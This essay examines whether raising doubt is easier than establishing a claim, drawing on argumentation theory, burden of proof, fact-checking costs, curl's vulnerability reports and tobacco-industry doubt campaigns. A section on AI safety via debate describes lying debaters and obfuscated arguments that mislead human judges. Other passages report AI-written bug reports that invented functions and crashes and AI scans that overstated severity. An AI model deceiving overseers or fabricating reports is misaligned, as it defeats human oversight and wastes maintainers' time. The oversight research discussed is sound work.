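# Casting Doubt and Establishing Claims: Is There an Asymmetry in Adversarial Argument?

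## What is the asymmetry between raising doubt and establishing a claim?

In most arguments, one party asserts something and has to support it, while the other only has to give reasons for not believing it yet. Courts, public debates and some proposed methods for supervising AI systems rely on opposed parties to bring out the truth, so it matters whether this asymmetry favours the party that raises doubts.

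In an example from van Laar and Krabbe's *The burden of criticism* (2011), Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism, because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether arsenic might be taking the place of phosphorus. To answer this one-line question properly, Bruce has to explain that phosphorus forms part of the backbone of DNA and of the molecule that carries energy in cells, that the corresponding arsenic compounds break down quickly in water, that biologists know of no organism that manages without phosphorus, and perhaps that nobody has put anything exotic into this tube. If he leaves out a step, Wilma can ask about that too.

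### Claims, objections and refutations

A claim is a statement someone puts forward for others to accept, such as Bruce's statement that the tube is lifeless. The proponent must establish the claim, and the objector argues against it, with or without defending a rival claim. Wilma can doubt Bruce's claim without holding that something lives in the tube, and van Laar and Krabbe insist that Bruce may not demand proof of life from her merely because she doubts him. If she also asserts that there is life in the tube, she becomes a second proponent, and each of them has a statement to defend.

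An objection is a reason for doubting a claim, and it may be sound or unsound. A refutation is an argument that shows a claim or an objection to be false or unsupported, rather than just making people doubt it. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, makes a similar distinction. For him "objection" is the widest term and even covers a complaint that evidence was obtained illegally, while a refutation is a successful counter-argument, one that requires the other side to give up the argument it targets. Proponents can also refute objections, as Bruce refutes Wilma's if he shows that arsenic cannot do the job.

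Objections also differ in what they attack. Suppose that an object looks red and someone concludes that it is red. One objector attacks the conclusion by producing evidence that the object is white. Another attacks the link between how the object looks and what colour it is by pointing out that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp is not evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red under a red lamp. The philosopher John Pollock, who came up with the lamp example, calls the first kind of objection "rebutting" and the second "undercutting", and Walton retells the example using these names. Wilma's question about arsenic is an undercutting objection. She would have made a rebutting one if she had said that she put arsenic-eating microbes into the tube herself.

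Undercutting requires evidence, but not about the colour of the object, so it seems well suited to someone who needs only to raise doubt. Pollock's objector *knows* that the lamp is red. Saying that the lamp might be red, because nobody has shown otherwise, requires much less, and how much that objection counts depends on who has to check the lamp. Walton notes that some critical questions bring an argument down as soon as somebody asks them, while others don't until the questioner backs them with evidence.

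### Four asymmetries under one name

People who say that doubt is easier to spread than to dispel may mean any of four things, some of which can be true while others are false.

Answering a point takes more work than making it, an asymmetry often called Brandolini's law. For example, a chemist's offhand suggestion at a laboratory meeting might send a colleague away for a week of measurements. If the measurements rule the suggestion out and everyone present understands them, the chemist has gained nothing, because the extra work becomes an advantage only when somebody runs out of time or patience. An objector can also make the reply easier or harder. If Wilma asks only "Are you sure?", Bruce can't tell what would satisfy her, whereas with the question about arsenic he knows exactly what he has to show. Van Laar and Krabbe argue that a good critic discloses the grounds of her doubt on request.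 They make this a strict duty only where she challenges something that both sides had been taking for granted, for instance that life needs phosphorus.

The target asymmetry is that one side must get the audience to accept a claim, while the other succeeds if the audience stays unsure. According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), the jurist John Henry Wigmore described the burden of proof in these terms, saying that whoever wants another person to act bears the risk of "nonaction because of doubt". Even in a criminal trial where both sides have equal time, every point is as quick to answer as to make, and the judge follows all of it perfectly, the defence wins if the judge thinks guilt is only somewhat more likely than not. How much doubt is enough depends on the standard of proof.

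An audience asymmetry arises when listeners cannot tell answered points from unanswered ones, or strong points from weak ones. Two candidates for club treasurer might have equal time and an equal need to win votes, and each might fully answer everything the other says. If the members remember how many points each candidate made but forget which ones survived, the candidate with the longer list gains. Twenty poor reasons would help a candidate with such an audience equally whether they supported a claim or cast doubt on it.

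Lastly, a debate's format, meaning its speaking order and time limits, can give one side an advantage. An accusation made in the closing minute of a timed debate goes unanswered, even if the answer would take five words and the audience would understand it immediately. If the speaking order were reversed, the other side would have the advantage.

All four factors operate together when Bruce and Wilma have a minute left on a live radio programme. His answer is longer than her question, she only needs to leave listeners in doubt, few of them can judge the chemistry, and he runs out of time halfway through.

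None of this shows which of them is being honest. Bruce may never have tested the tube, in which case Wilma is serving the public by raising doubts. Or Wilma may know that the arsenic idea is hopeless. Either the proponent or the objector can be dishonest, so an advantage for whoever argues falsely is different from an advantage for whoever only objects. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

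### AI debate and its founding premise

The distinction matters for AI safety because one proposal uses adversarial argument to train AI systems. Developers often rely on people to tell a system which of its answers are good, but this fails when people cannot tell. For such cases, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue before a human judge. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. The judge may know far less than the debaters because the judge only has to decide who argued better, not find the answer unaided.

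Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each objection and each answer takes one line, so the example lacks the asymmetry in effort between objecting and answering. The debaters also stay on a single line of argument; if Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose. In competitive debating, judges penalise a speaker who leaves any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of those arguments, though they concede that a human judge may still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another point made alongside it is misleading.

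The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The authors say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question, but they show how it could be. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number *x*, far too many for the judge to count. Bob, who thinks the total is false, asks for the count up to *x*/2. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. Each round halves the disputed range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about *n* rounds, or roughly forty for a trillion numbers. At the end the two disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

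This example illustrates a general result from the theory of computation. A judge who can run only quick procedures (those whose running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question) can settle the problems in the class called NP by checking answers from a single system. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The authors present this as an analogy, since neither human judges nor trained systems behave like the idealised ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original scheme assumed an honest debater able to carry out an exponentially long computation. Bob's method also works only if he can tell which half is wrong, and he can't do this in what researchers call an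 obfuscated argument, where neither debater can locate the error.

In the prime-counting game the objector has the easier job, which is what the designers want because Alice's claim is false. If her claim is true and Bob's objection is the lie, the premise requires that refuting the objection be easier for Alice than maintaining it is for Bob. So debate works as intended only if the advantage goes to whichever debater is telling the truth, in either role. If objectors always had the advantage, the judge would be misled whenever the proponent was right.

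In a toy experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had an honest player and a liar take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and defend it, but only 74.4% when the liar could win by getting the classifier to choose any wrong digit. This uncommitted liar is the closest the experiment comes to an objector who defends no rival claim. Against the uncommitted liar, the honest player won 67.4% of games when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. These results suggest that what the liar has to achieve and who moves first can matter a good deal, even when every move takes the same effort. But they come from a classifier and a search program,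 with pixels that neither player could falsify, and the classifier always had to choose a digit, so the liar could not win just by leaving it uncertain. They don't show how large either effect would be in an argument between people.

The authors write that debate would be useless if the best strategy turned out to be arguing that nobody can ever know anything for certain. But "nobody can know" is sometimes the right answer, so they want judges to reward it when the debater successfully argues that ignorance is justified.

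There is some evidence that lying is hard work. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes informal games in which two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The honest player tended to win. The organisers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, in fairness to the liar, who had to invent consistent details. The dishonest player therefore had the harder task, in a game where both players had a claim to defend.

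### Consultancy

To find out what an opponent adds, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced one, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer half the time and an incorrect one otherwise. In their study, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The experts, mostly student debaters, had the full text and could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4, then a leading language model, took the experts' place, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

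Consultancy resembles ordinary use of an AI system because a user is usually deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that using consultancy for comparison can make the unopposed condition look artificially poor, since the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would never have given. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested one remedy, open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses the answer to defend.

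The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy measures how much opposition helps a judge. It cannot show whether objecting is easier than proposing, because each side in those debates defended its own answer. Each was therefore both proponent and objector, and neither could win by leaving the judge undecided. The roles separate when one system offers an answer and a critic only attacks it, as with prosecution and defence or Bruce and Wilma.

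To test whether the side that only needs to raise doubt has a built-in advantage, we have to hold honesty fixed and change the role. If a false objection to a true claim succeeds more often than a false claim does against a sound objection, then objecting has an advantage. If the two succeed equally often, any advantage a liar has comes from something else.

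## Does it cost more to answer a claim than to make one?

In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy needed to produce it. His remark gave the difference in effort between making a point and answering it its popular name. He had just been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* when he watched a televised political talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio, which prompted the remark.

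Brandolini's law is an adage, and its tenfold ratio is a figure of speech that Brandolini did not base on any measurement. There is probably no single ratio to measure, because the effort needed to refute a claim depends on who has to be convinced. A chemist could deal with Wilma's question about arsenic in one sentence to another chemist but need half an hour with a radio audience. The effort needed to produce a falsehood varies just as much. Passing on a rumour takes seconds, while forging a document may take weeks.

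The adage is also about claims made with little care for the truth. If it is right, careless people have an advantage over careful ones, whether they are proponents or objectors.

### What goes into an answer

Suppose a resident writes one sentence online, saying that the city closed half of its libraries last year. A local reporter who wants to answer has much more to do. She has to find the source of the figure, which may be a comment under a photograph of a locked door. She then checks the council's records and learns that nine of the eighteen branches did close, seven of them for a fortnight while builders repaired the roofs. A flat denial would be false, so she has to explain the context briefly enough that people will read it. She also has to reach those who saw the post, many of whom don't read her newspaper.

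The reporter also could not have known at the start that the post was misleading. A checker does most of this work whether the claim is true or false, which matters when claims arrive in bulk.

In *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking*, Hassan, Adair, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) estimate that professionals need about a day to research and write up a typical claim. The figure describes ordinary practice and does not come from a timed experiment. An eight-hour day spent checking a claim that took a minute to make gives a ratio of 480 to 1, far above Brandolini's 10 to 1, but the ratio is 1 to 1 if a politician's staff spent a day preparing the claim.

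In *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia, Flammini and colleagues (2016) looked at delay instead. They collected tweets that linked to websites known for false stories and tweets that linked to fact-checking sites, and compared the two over time. Sharing of fact-checks typically lagged behind sharing of false stories by 10 to 20 hours. That lag includes both the time it takes to write a correction and the time it takes people to notice and share it. It doesn't show whether the same people saw both the false stories and the fact-checks. By the next day, many readers have moved on and have to be reached again. A speaker in a live debate has even less time to respond, only minutes.

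### When one counterexample is enough

Logic can make a universal claim easier to refute than to defend. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in the 1930s that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, whereas one black swan refutes it. Finding a counterexample may be hard. Europeans had no black swan until Dutch sailors found one in western Australia in 1697. But once someone has found one, showing it takes no longer than asserting that all swans are white. AI debate relies on the same logic when it lets the honest debater win by exposing a single flaw.

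Claims of existence, by contrast, are harder to refute than to establish. One black swan is enough to establish that there is a black swan somewhere, but to refute the claim we would have to search everywhere. An objector who says that there must be a mistake somewhere in a long study makes such a claim, and the study's author can't refute it without checking the whole study. If the objector says that the mistake is in the third table, the author has only that table to check.

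Many disputed claims are neither universal nor existential. People often illustrate Brandolini's law with the belief that vaccines cause autism, which is a claim about rates, so a vaccinated child without autism doesn't refute it. The 1998 paper that started the scare described twelve children, and researchers who answered it had to compare autism rates among hundreds of thousands.

A determined defender can maintain even a universal claim despite a counterexample. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, and in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general. A hypothesis H yields a prediction O only together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, for example that the telescope works. If O is false, it follows only that H or at least one of the assumptions is false, so a defender of H can always blame an assumption.

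Sometimes the defender is right to keep the theory and give up another assumption instead. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that every planet was already known, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier then tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, but astronomers searched for decades without finding it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit in 1915.

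Answering a claim takes more work when the defender makes excuses, because each excuse is a new claim. Someone who says that all swans are white can respond to a black swan by saying that a prankster dyed it, and when the feathers turn out to be naturally black, that it must be some other species. Both excuses take seconds to make, but the objector has to investigate both. Popper proposed changing an auxiliary assumption only if the change makes the theory more testable. The proposal that Neptune existed satisfies this rule because Le Verrier said where to look for the planet. But the rule binds only people who accept it, so a counterexample is an easy answer mainly among people who have agreed beforehand on what would count as one.

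### Answering the same claim many times

Brandolini's comparison is between one falsehood and one refutation. People repeat falsehoods, however, and they can repeat refutations too.

Suppose that repeating a false claim takes one minute, researching the first answer takes ten hours, and reposting that answer takes two minutes. If the claim appears *n* times and somebody answers it every time, the average answer takes 600/*n* + 2 minutes. The first answer takes about 600 times as long as the claim. After 75 appearances, the average is 10 minutes, or ten times as long as the claim, which happens to be Brandolini's ratio. After 600, it is 3 minutes. The average never falls below 2 minutes, because each answer still has to be posted. If software can find and post the stored answer in six seconds, the average falls below one minute after about 670 appearances, so answering the claim then takes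 less time than making it.

The claimant can make answering take longer by varying the claim. Suppose one repetition in twenty differs enough from the original to need another hour of research. This adds three minutes to the average answer, so the floor rises from 2 minutes to 5 where a person posts the answers, and from 6 seconds to just over 3 minutes where software does. Automation therefore helps most against people who repeat themselves word for word. The calculation also leaves out how many people each post reaches. If every repetition finds new readers and the answers don't, those readers stay misinformed even if answering takes little time.

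### AI-written claims: the curl project

AI can reduce the time it takes both to make a claim and to answer one, and the ratio between them depends on which time falls by the larger proportion. In the earlier example, the claim took a minute to write and eight hours to fact-check. If an AI system writes the claim in six seconds and does three quarters of the fact-checker's work, the fact-checker still needs two hours. Both tasks then take less time, but the ratio rises from 480 to 1 to 1,200 to 1.

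The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Anyone may report a suspected security flaw, and a team of seven experienced maintainers decides whether it is real. The reporter is claiming that a flaw exists, and also objecting to the belief that curl is safe. The team can't leave the matter undecided, because a real flaw would put users at risk.

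From April 2019, curl paid bounties for confirmed flaws. In the first five and a half years, according to founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, the team received 477 reports. It confirmed 73 (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs, and rejected 311 as neither. The median time from receiving a report to confirming it as a vulnerability was 36 hours. Stenberg didn't consider the rejected reports much of a burden then, because the team could dismiss the worst ones in a few minutes. Wrong reports took the most time when they were long and well written.

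Language models made it easy to write reports like that. One that Stenberg examined in a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, described a fault in a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and an invented debugging session. By July 2025, such "AI slop" accounted for about 20% of submissions, and only about 5% of the year's reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

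These figures give a rough estimate of how long the team spent checking reports for each real vulnerability. When 15.4% of reports were genuine, it checked about six and a half to find one, which took 10 to 78 hours. At 5%, it checked twenty, which took 30 to 240 hours. The estimate assumes that an average report took equally long to check in both periods, and Stenberg's range is a guess. But it illustrates how a fall in the quality of claims can triple the time needed to find a true one, even if no single claim becomes harder to answer.

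The reporters had little to lose. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation after a rejected report, but the user can then open a new account. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report, refundable if the report was sound, but decided against it, partly because it would deter people who had found real flaws. Instead, curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

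The project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without a bounty, and Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that the team confirmed went back to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of that post. Maintainers of other projects noticed the same change, which suggests that the end of the bounty was not the main cause. In *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better AI tools.

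The workload grew anyway. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) records that in May 2026 the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In late October his weekly letter mentioned about ten a day. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that every report of the preceding months had involved AI to some extent and that they were "typically accurate and correct". The curl team was therefore overloaded by mostly true claims, rather than by the bullshit Brandolini complained about. A correct report takes even more work than a false one, because someone has to verify it, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, and write a public advisory.

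In his talk, Stenberg quotes a calculation by the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in wages, not counting any fixes. That is about 9 cents to make each claim and $36 to check it, or roughly 400 to 1. The half hour is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't show how many of the findings were real.

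In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, its service for checking open-source code. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team agreed that five (11%) were vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the weakness it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, but most of them overstated its importance. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the other reports that curl received in 2026. Part of that difference may be because the team had recently raised its threshold for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability.

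The AI was usually right that the code had a flaw but usually wrong about whether the flaw mattered to security. The first question is much easier to check. The claim that a flaw exists is existential, and a reporter can establish it with a reproducer, a small program that makes the flaw appear when the team runs it. Stenberg points out on his blog that a reporter who doesn't provide one pushes that work onto the maintainers. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the harder parts of reporting, but Stenberg says that it now takes "just a prompt or two". In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious memory error in curl together with a complete setup for reproducing it, and the team confirmed it within hours. But people have to discuss whether an odd combination of settings that no user has ever tried counts as a security problem, because running a program can't settle that.

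Where software can do the checking, the asymmetry almost disappears. When outsiders propose changes to curl's code, about 200 automated jobs test each proposal. At the start of 2026, Stenberg said that nobody needed to spend time on a proposal until it had passed. The maintainers wrote the tests once and reuse them on every submission, as with the six-second answer in the earlier calculation. But the tests weren't a complete defence. Stenberg reports that by October the project had limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, after a steep rise in changes written with AI. Some of these changes were poor and came with long explanations that the contributors may not have understood.

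The curl project has mostly had to limit the attention it gives to vulnerability reports. It refused all of them throughout July 2026, and Stenberg describes the effect on the maintainers as bliss. He knew of no harm to users, though he admitted it was too early to tell. Since 26 October, reporters have had to submit less serious flaws in public, where anybody can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report but hopes it will spread the work among more people. Public reporting might also make answers easier to reuse. Several people running the same tools often find the same flaw, sometimes on successive days, and a reporter who can look up an existing verdict has less reason to ask for another.

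### AI-written answers

AI has made some answers much cheaper as well. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that splits a long text into individual factual statements, searches Google for each one, and judges whether the results support it. On about 16,000 statements, the system agreed with paid human checkers 72% of the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the system right in 76. It cost $0.19 per text, against $4 for the human checkers. The statements were mostly simple facts that a search engine can settle, so the result is weak evidence about cases like the reporter's libraries, where the figure was accurate and the problem was missing context. The models tested were also much weaker than those of 2026.

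Explaining also takes less work than it used to. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a short conversation with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth. No fact-checking organisation could argue with each of its readers individually.

The largest public trial of AI-written corrections is on the social network X. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and X shows a note to everyone once enough raters who usually disagree with one another judge it helpful. X now lets AI systems write notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped increase the number of notes shown to everyone by 86%. Most of these AI-written notes appeared on posts for which no human had proposed a note, so AI was largely answering claims that would otherwise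 have gone unanswered. Human writers still did well on topics that were changing quickly or needed more nuance.

Helpfulness ratings don't measure accuracy, and having more notes doesn't mean they arrive sooner. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) lists coverage and speed among the programme's persistent problems. It examines Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok, X's language model, drafts a note on a post that someone has flagged and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes. This saves people the drafting, but they still have to read and judge each version.

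X's raters and many of curl's maintainers are volunteers. AI can write as many notes and reports as anyone wants, but the number of people willing to judge them has not grown to match. Ignoring an AI-written note on X leaves a misleading post uncorrected, as it would have been before, whereas ignoring an AI-written report to curl may leave a real vulnerability in software that runs on billions of devices.

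## When is it enough to leave an audience unsure?

If the curl team ignores a report, the code stays as it is. Every undecided question has a default outcome like this, and a party that prefers the default only has to keep the audience from deciding.

### Presumption and burden of proof

The Oxford logician Richard Whately brought the legal ideas of presumption and burden of proof into the general study of argument in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He wrote that a view has the presumption in its favour if its "pre-occupation of the ground" means it stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it. The burden of proof then lies on whoever disputes it. Whately told speakers to work out which side has the presumption before they begin. He compared a speaker who has the presumption but overlooks it to troops who could hold a fortress but march out to fight in the open.

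Whately presumed in favour of existing institutions, including the Church, and some later readers suspect that he was protecting his own religious beliefs. An atheist could just as easily put the burden of proof on those who defend the institutions, and then both sides would claim to have won whenever neither had proved its case. So the choice of who bears the burden needs a justification that both sides can accept.

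In *Burden of Proof*, Walton relates the burden to three familiar fallacies: attacking the arguer, assuming what you are supposed to prove, and arguing from ignorance. Legal theorists distinguish between burdens that ordinary speech treats as one. The burden of persuasion is the burden of proof in the strict sense, because the side that bears it loses if the matter is still undecided at the end. The burden of production is only a duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider a point. In many courts, for example, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The tactical burden falls on whoever would lose if the argument stopped now.

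When Wilma asks about arsenic, the tactical burden shifts to Bruce, and a full answer would shift it back to her. But Bruce has the burden of persuasion throughout, and he has not met it if the listener is only half convinced of his claim.

Whether it is enough to leave an audience unsure matters only if somebody has to make a decision. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that courts exist to make practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often just want to raise or lower one another's confidence. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports that they accuse argumentation theorists of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to everyday talk. Suppose Wilma's question lowers a colleague's confidence from 95% to 85%. Over lunch, there is no need to ask who won, but if the colleague is about to pour the tube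 down the sink, it matters a lot whether 85% is enough.

### Why courts let the defence win by doubt

A defence lawyer who shows that the only witness saw the robber at night from fifty metres away may have done enough to win an acquittal. The lawyer doesn't have to say who the robber was. Courts allow this because they regard convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

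Taken literally, Blackstone's ratio gives a standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability of guilt, and count a wrongful acquittal as a loss of 1 and a wrongful conviction as a loss of 10. Acquitting then has an expected loss of *p*, and convicting has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*). Convicting is better only if *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. More generally, if acting wrongly is *k* times as bad as wrongly doing nothing, one should act only when the probability that acting is right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). In an ordinary civil suit the two mistakes are about equally bad, so *k* is 1 and the standard is 50%. Courts mostly refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, but the formula explains why the standard is higher in a criminal trial.

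The formula can also give a standard below 50%. Suppose that leaving a poisonous chemical on sale is four times as bad as banning a harmless one. Then *k* is 1/4, and the government should ban the chemical once the probability of harm exceeds 20%. The manufacturer can't win just by leaving the government unsure, because an unsure government will ban the chemical. Whether a presumption for the objector is appropriate or perverse therefore depends on which mistake does more damage.

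### When finding nothing is evidence

Objectors often say that a claim hasn't been proved. Treating that as a reason to believe the opposite is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks list as a fallacy. A standard example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has shown that they don't.

Tuzet (2015) distinguishes two situations that "no evidence" can describe. You may not know whether there are footprints in the snow, or you may have looked and know that there are none. He also distinguishes conclusions about what is true from conclusions about what a court must treat as true. An acquittal is the second kind, because the court can treat a defendant as innocent without finding that he is.

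Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some arguments from ignorance are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. On their probabilistic account, failing to find something is stronger evidence that it is absent when the search was more likely to find it. Suppose a laboratory test detects 95% of harmful drugs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A harmless drug then passes 90% of the time and a harmful one 5% of the time, so a pass is 18 times as likely if the drug is harmless. Someone who was 50% confident that the drug was harmless should now be about 95% confident. If the test detects only 10% of harmful drugs and flags 5% of harmless ones, a pass should raise that confidence from 50% to only about 51%, and with no test it should stay at 50%.

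*Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses Walton's example of a respectable argument from ignorance, which concludes that the pesticide quintozene doesn't harm people. This argument rests partly on experiments that looked for harm, unlike the argument that God doesn't exist because nobody has proved that he does. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends the approach to other classic fallacies, such as circular arguments, and treats their strength as depending on content rather than form.

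A company can truthfully say on the first day of sale that nobody has proved its product harmful. On this account, the statement shouldn't change anyone's mind, because nobody has looked for harm yet. But the company doesn't need to change anyone's mind if the other side bears the burden of proof.

### The threshold model

The simplest way to work out how much easier it is to block a claim than to establish the opposite is to use odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 75% means 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

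Suppose that a health ministry will restrict a food additive only if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 75%, and that the odds of harm are now 9 to 1. An objector produces a study that cuts the odds by a factor of 3, to 3 to 1. The probability of harm is then exactly 75%, so the ministry does not restrict the additive. To establish by the same standard that the additive is harmless, the objector would have to bring the odds below 1 to 3, which takes a factor of more than 27. If the studies are independent and each cuts the odds by a factor of 3, one is enough to block the restriction, but four are needed to show that the additive is safe. After one study, the objector has blocked the restriction even though the ministry still thinks the additive is three times as likely to be harmful as safe.

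Suppose an audience starts with odds of *O* to 1 in favor of a claim and needs odds of *S* to 1 to act on it. Blocking action requires lowering the odds by a factor of *O*/*S*. Establishing the opposite claim to the same standard requires lowering them by a factor of *O* × *S*, which is *S*² times as large. *S*² is 9 at a standard of 75% and 100 at the 91% standard that follows from Blackstone's ratio. At 50%, *S* is 1, so the two factors are equal.

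There is also no gap when the audience has to pick the likelier of two answers, as the judges did in Michael and colleagues' debates, because any doubt about one answer supports the other. If one answer starts at 90%, the objector has to cut its odds by a factor of 9 to make the two equally likely, and the slightest further evidence makes the rival win. With more than two answers, the objector's job may be harder. If the leading answer has a probability of 90% and its rivals have 6% and 4%, general doubt about the leader raises both rivals in proportion, so the objector has to cut the leader's odds by a factor of 15 to bring the stronger rival level with it.

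The proponent is at the greatest disadvantage when little evidence exists. If the odds start even and the standard is 75%, the proponent has to find evidence that triples the odds, while the objector can win without presenting any. Some designers of AI debate protocols put the burden on the proponent to make false claims harder to establish, but this makes true ones harder to establish too.

An objector can also argue for a higher standard of proof without disputing the evidence. If the ministry decides that it needs a probability above 90%, odds of 9 to 1 are no longer enough. Michaels (2020), in *Science for Sale*, describes corporate experts who dismiss animal studies as irrelevant, human data as unrepresentative and exposure data as unreliable, and who always find "not enough proof of harm, or not enough proof of enough harm". Asking for proof of "enough harm" also changes the claim,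 because a scientist who has shown that the additive causes illness now has to show that it causes a lot of illness.

There is little direct evidence of how much the burden of proof affects who wins a live argument. Debate Central, a website for debaters, says that opposition teams win roughly 60% of the time in a format where the other team must prove the motion. But the two teams also speak in a different order, so the burden may not be the reason.

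### The tobacco industry sells doubt

The best-known example of organised doubt is the cigarette industry's response to lung cancer, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarises the story. In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, published "Cancer by the Carton". The following year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours, and newspapers across the country covered the result.

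The heads of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. They hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a respected geneticist, C. C. Little. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet emphasised research that favoured the industry and questioned the rest. The notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a history of climate denial, mention a Hill and Knowlton newsletter with the headline "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". The report may well have been true, since nuns do sometimes get lung cancer, but it is compatible with smoking causing most cases.

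In 1969 the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson prepared a nine-page proposal for advertisements that would include text defending smoking. The proposal contained the line "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a means of establishing a controversy. Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, may have written it, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. The company produced such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups.

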